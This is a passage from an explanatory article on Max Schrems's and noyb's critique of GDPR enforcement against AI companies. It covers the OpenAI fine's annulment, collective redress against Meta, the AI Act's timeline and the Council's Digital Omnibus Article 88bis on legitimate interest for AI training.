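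Still, Arnal and Schrems both object to the lack of a prompt, binding decision. With one in 2024, Meta would have known whether it could train its model, and noyb would have had something to appeal. They disagree about what should happen when there is no decision. Arnal thinks waiting harms companies that could lawfully have launched, while Schrems thinks the company should not use the data without consent in the first place.

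### How OpenAI's case moved to Ireland

Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI.

*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains the court's reasons, which became public later and concern only jurisdiction. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. It then set up an Irish subsidiary, which the DPC formally recognised as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish infringements from before that date. The court ruled that once OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, every case without a final decision had to move there. It upheld the first of OpenAI's ten grounds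 of appeal and did not examine the other nine, so it never considered whether the training had been lawful.

A company under investigation can therefore change its regulator by opening an office in another country before the authority decides. The firm calls the choice of country "a strategic lever for risk management". This fits Schrems's complaint, which noyb published in 2023, that companies know Ireland as "the 'go to' jurisdiction for non-enforcement". OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to want a single regulator. The DPC can still take up the Italian allegations, but it would be doing so more than three years after ChatGPT's launch.

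The Italian authority's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 had more effect than its later fine. Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training.

### Suing instead of complaining

Schrems's remedy is collective redress, which lets approved organisations such as noyb sue in various countries, not only where the company has its headquarters. These cases go directly to court rather than through the DPC, so a slow or lenient lead authority cannot hold them up. noyb argues that an injunction would also force Meta to delete any AI system it had trained unlawfully, including the whole model if European data were mixed with other data.

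noyb threatened Meta with such an action in May 2025 and gave it until 21 May to respond, The Star's *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025) reported. Schrems pointed to the possible damages: if each of Meta's roughly 400 million European users could claim €500, the total would be €200 billion. That is about fifty times what the DPC has imposed in fines since 2018. Even a 2% chance of having to pay it would, on average, cost Meta €4 billion, so a threat on this scale could change the calculation that Schrems complains about.

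But €200 billion is a very high upper limit. Reaching it would require a court to find the training unlawful, every user to claim damages, and each to show harm worth €500. noyb says only that damages of this kind are usually in the hundreds or thousands of euros per person. The courts can also be slow. Schrems's own lawsuit against Facebook in Austria took eleven years.

noyb has not yet sued Meta over AI training. In November 2026, noyb's official list of collective actions still had the injunction against Meta as "planned", with no court or filing date. The organisation calls collective redress its "primary new approach to enforcement" in noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!* (2026), while conceding that many details are still unclear. Its first such lawsuit, filed in Vienna on 9 June 2026, is against the credit agency CRIF.

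## How does he compare the GDPR with newer AI legislation?

Schrems doubts that new laws will help while companies can ignore the ones Europe already has. He told KuppingerCole that if legislators keep adding rules that nobody follows, "then the whole point of legislation is not really there". He was talking about European digital law in general, and he did not respond when the interviewer called "the EU act", apparently meaning the AI Act, very helpful.

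He does not seem to have published a detailed comparison of the GDPR and the AI Act, although he discussed the AI Act in a filmed interview with Transcend, a privacy software company. He has said much more about the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's November 2025 plan to amend both laws and other digital legislation. He thinks one of its articles would remove most of the limits the GDPR now sets on AI companies.

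### Product safety and personal rights

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, works mainly like the safety rules for machinery or toys, in that a company's duties depend on how much harm its product could do. The Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring. It classes others as high-risk, including software that sorts job applications or rates people's credit. Companies that build high-risk systems must assess the risks, document the design and test for accuracy before selling them. Companies that offer chatbots have a lighter duty to make sure users can tell they are talking to a machine. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, must document the models and publish a summary of the training data. Most other AI faces almost no duties under the Act.

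The GDPR instead gives rights to the person whose data a company uses, even if the product is harmless. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a child murderer, can argue under the GDPR that OpenAI processed false data about him. The AI Act would help him much less, because its accuracy requirements apply to high-risk systems and a general chatbot is not normally one. He might learn from the summary of training data which large collections OpenAI used, but not whether he appears in them.

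Schrems could report a suspected breach of the AI Act to a national market surveillance authority, which takes such reports into account but need not decide each one. The Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in certain decisions about them, but no right to compensation like the one in the GDPR. Both laws allow collective redress, the remedy he now favours.

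National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. OpenAI therefore answers to the Commission for its models and to Ireland's data protection authority for its use of personal data. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, wanted the AI Office to also supervise products that a company builds on its own model. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* lists the exceptions the Council proposed, including policing, border control, the courts and banks. Supervision by the AI Office avoids the GDPR's dependence on one country's authority, which is Schrems's main complaint, but the Commission could also be slow or lenient.

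The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. A developer that fully complies with the Act can still break the GDPR by training on personal data without a legal basis.

Much of the Act does not apply yet. In December 2026, the following parts do:

- the bans on certain uses, since February 2025;
- the duties of developers of general-purpose models, since August 2025;
- the main duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI, since August 2026.

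The duties for high-risk systems were also due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys. The Council gave its final approval in June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported, and the changes took effect in July. Until the duties apply, someone unfairly rejected by recruitment software will have to rely mostly on older laws, including the GDPR.

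### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

That postponement was one half of the Digital Omnibus. The other half, which the EU has not adopted, would amend the GDPR. Its most disputed provision concerns legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI.

The Commission's version, Article 88c, would recognise developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, a company would still have to show that it needs the data and pass a balancing test. It would also have to limit the data it uses, be transparent and give people an unconditional right to object. Today, a company can refuse an objection if it shows compelling grounds.

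The member states initially rejected the article in their April 2026 draft, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A June draft also left the article out. Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July, and by September a draft with a new Article 88bis had leaked. The member states' ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed on a revised text on 21 October, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

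According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, the agreement would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. The balancing test would remain, because it is part of that legal basis. The Council also added that safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

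noyb replies that this adds nothing, since Article 21 and the general duty to put safeguards in place apply anyway. For the typical case of a company training on people's posts, noyb is right. Article 21 already covers any processing based on legitimate interest, so the Council's wording helps only people whose data a company uses on some other basis. The Commission had offered users an objection that a company could not refuse, and the Council seems to have replaced it with the ordinary one.

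The Council's text would also bar companies from deliberately collecting sensitive data, such as health information, for training, though such data could remain in a dataset incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This provision may matter more to developers than Article 88bis, because they can already argue that they have a legitimate interest, whereas Article 9 has no exception that clearly fits the sensitive details in scraped web pages.

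Another change concerns pseudonymised data, from which a company has removed names and other direct identifiers. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The Council kept the definition but added an Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people it describes. An AI developer that bought such a dataset could then fall outside the GDPR. Schrems's own, more cautious suggestion for health research would keep such data under the GDPR.

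### Would AI companies win the balancing test automatically?

noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement of 23 October, claims that under Article 88bis the use of personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful. On noyb's reading, the law would simply assume that a company's interest outweighs people's rights. Schrems put it a little less strongly in the same statement: companies' profits "would typically trump" the right to privacy.

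Cornelißen's account does not support the word "automatically". A rule that lets companies rely on legitimate interest would normally still require them to meet the conditions for doing so. Ströbele Romero (2026) likewise wrote in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that, under the draft of 2 October, companies could invoke legitimate interest if they met certain standards. But "typically" is harder to dismiss. Companies can already claim a legitimate interest in AI training, so a court may ask what the new article adds, and one possible answer is that legislators wanted the balance to favour the companies.

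Meta's safeguards carried weight in the Cologne case, and under the EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping, a developer can also improve its position in the balancing test by, for example, not collecting certain kinds of data. If Article 88bis leaves the test as it is, companies will still need such measures. If courts read the article as a presumption in the companies' favour, companies will have less reason to take them, and the Irish regulator may find it harder to maintain its view that training on private messages is unlawful.

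Both versions also have a wide scope. They cover operating AI as well as developing it, so they could apply to an insurer that runs its customers' records through an AI system, not only to companies that train models. noyb adds that the article would affect people who have never been customers of an AI company, and would cover things they typed into chats or social networks decades ago. Schrems said Google, Meta and Microsoft could use their data "for any project that involves some 'AI' component". Here he directs his older objection, that "AI" is not a purpose, at the legislators.

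Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia raised a related objection. They argued that a special rule for AI would break with the GDPR's principle of applying in the same way to every technology. In its written comments, which the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) reproduces, Latvia warned that an exception for a single technology could fragment the law. Under such an exception, the insurer might find it easier to justify analysing the same records with AI than with ordinary software.

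However, Article 88bis would not in itself release a company from the GDPR's other requirements, such as accuracy and a specific purpose, so noyb exaggerates when it claims that companies could do "basically anything". The Council does want to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, which could weaken another of the law's protections.

### "Digital expropriation"

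Schrems calls the plan "a digital expropriation of Europeans", a phrase he first used in September, when the Irish draft leaked, according to trend's *Datenschützer Schrems warnt vor EU-Plänen* (2026). He means that companies would take people's data without asking or paying. The phrase is more a political slogan than a legal argument, since the GDPR does not treat personal data as property and companies already use data without consent in many other situations. But it does capture what is unusual about the plan, which is that legislators would approve a new use of data that people handed over years ago for something else.

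He also calls the change the biggest gift member states have ever made to "US Big Tech". noyb explains that most European companies have less data and capital than their American rivals. It adds that data European companies store on foreign platforms could end up with providers in the US or China.

Google and Meta would certainly benefit, because they hold decades of European users' posts and messages. They may not benefit most, however, because the consent rule Schrems prefers could do more harm to a start-up that scrapes the web than to a company that can ask its own users for consent. noyb's earlier point about OpenAI and Mistral suggests that having the most data does not determine which company succeeds.

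noyb finds it absurd that governments are making these concessions while the heads of AI companies warn of enormous risks from their own products. The warnings are a reason to ask why AI should get better treatment than other technologies. They say little about this particular rule, though, because many of the dangers that AI executives describe, such as losing control of a powerful system, do not depend on whether a company asked for consent to train on someone's posts.

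The companies' critics include teachers' unions as well as privacy campaigners. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, a federation of these unions, asked governments to reject the leaked draft because it would let companies train AI on students' and teachers' data.

### Why governments want the change

The Commission says that Article 88c clarifies how companies may use personal data for AI, and that the whole package simplifies the rules while keeping a high level of protection. Clarity would be useful after more than two years of argument over legitimate interest.

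The Irish presidency stresses lower costs. In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White quotes Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, as saying the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Foreign minister Helen McEntee promised to maintain "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights". noyb had expected this position from Ireland because so many of the companies are based there. But Ireland could not have passed the text alone, and most other governments accepted it.

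Germany voted against the Council's text, as did Austria and Estonia, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, although noyb writes that the Council approved it "with the support of Germany". The German government thought the text protected trade secrets too weakly, wanted an assessment of the package's effects beforehand, and objected to part of the rules on cookie banners. It was not trying to protect people's data. It had also proposed exempting "low-risk" businesses, charities and individuals from the GDPR. By noyb's account in September, Germany wanted to abolish most rights to information and correction for AI systems, and to free authorities from handling the resulting complaints. Schrems is therefore right to see Germany as pushing for weaker rules.

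Spain pulled the other way. It wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data, and to anonymise them.

Outside the governments, opinion on the Commission's original article varies more than noyb's statements suggest. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported it provided that legislators added safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). The campaign network EDRi (2026) accepts that legitimate interest can be a valid basis if companies apply the three-step test correctly, but it worries about how courts and companies would interpret a special provision for AI. White reports that Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, which advises companies, is more critical and thinks the Commission's proposals on AI training "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify".

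Some supporters of reform share Schrems's doubts about passing more laws. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary that regretted the Council's cuts to the Commission's plan in June, warned that changing the text of the GDPR would achieve little without changing how authorities enforce it. Its author and Schrems would want very different things from better enforcement. But if authorities keep taking years over each case, a clearer rule on legitimate interest will not give companies or users a prompt answer.

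### What happens next

The Council's text is a negotiating position and does not yet change the law. Talks can start only when the European Parliament has agreed on its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. By then Lithuania will have taken over the Council presidency from Ireland.

The two members of Parliament in charge of the file disagree about its basic aim. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rules out compromises on data protection and cannot imagine that weakening it would make Europe more competitive. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "real" deregulation and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. She also wants to bring European data into trade talks with the US, so that American companies at least have to pay for it. Ströbele Romero reported in October that the two were working through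 more than 1,500 amendments. noyb expects much of Salla's party to support the AI provision, and expects the centre-left and many members to the right of her party to oppose it.

If Article 88bis becomes law, noyb hopes the Court of Justice will strike it down, as it did the EU's rules on storing everyone's phone and internet records. The Court would judge the article against the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which allows the use of personal data on the basis of consent "or some other legitimate basis laid down by law". Article 88bis would be such a law, so the Charter does not help noyb on consent. noyb would have to show that the article interferes with people's rights more than its aim justifies. The Charter also requires that data be used "for specified purposes", which gives Schrems a better argument if companies treat "AI" as a sufficient purpose.
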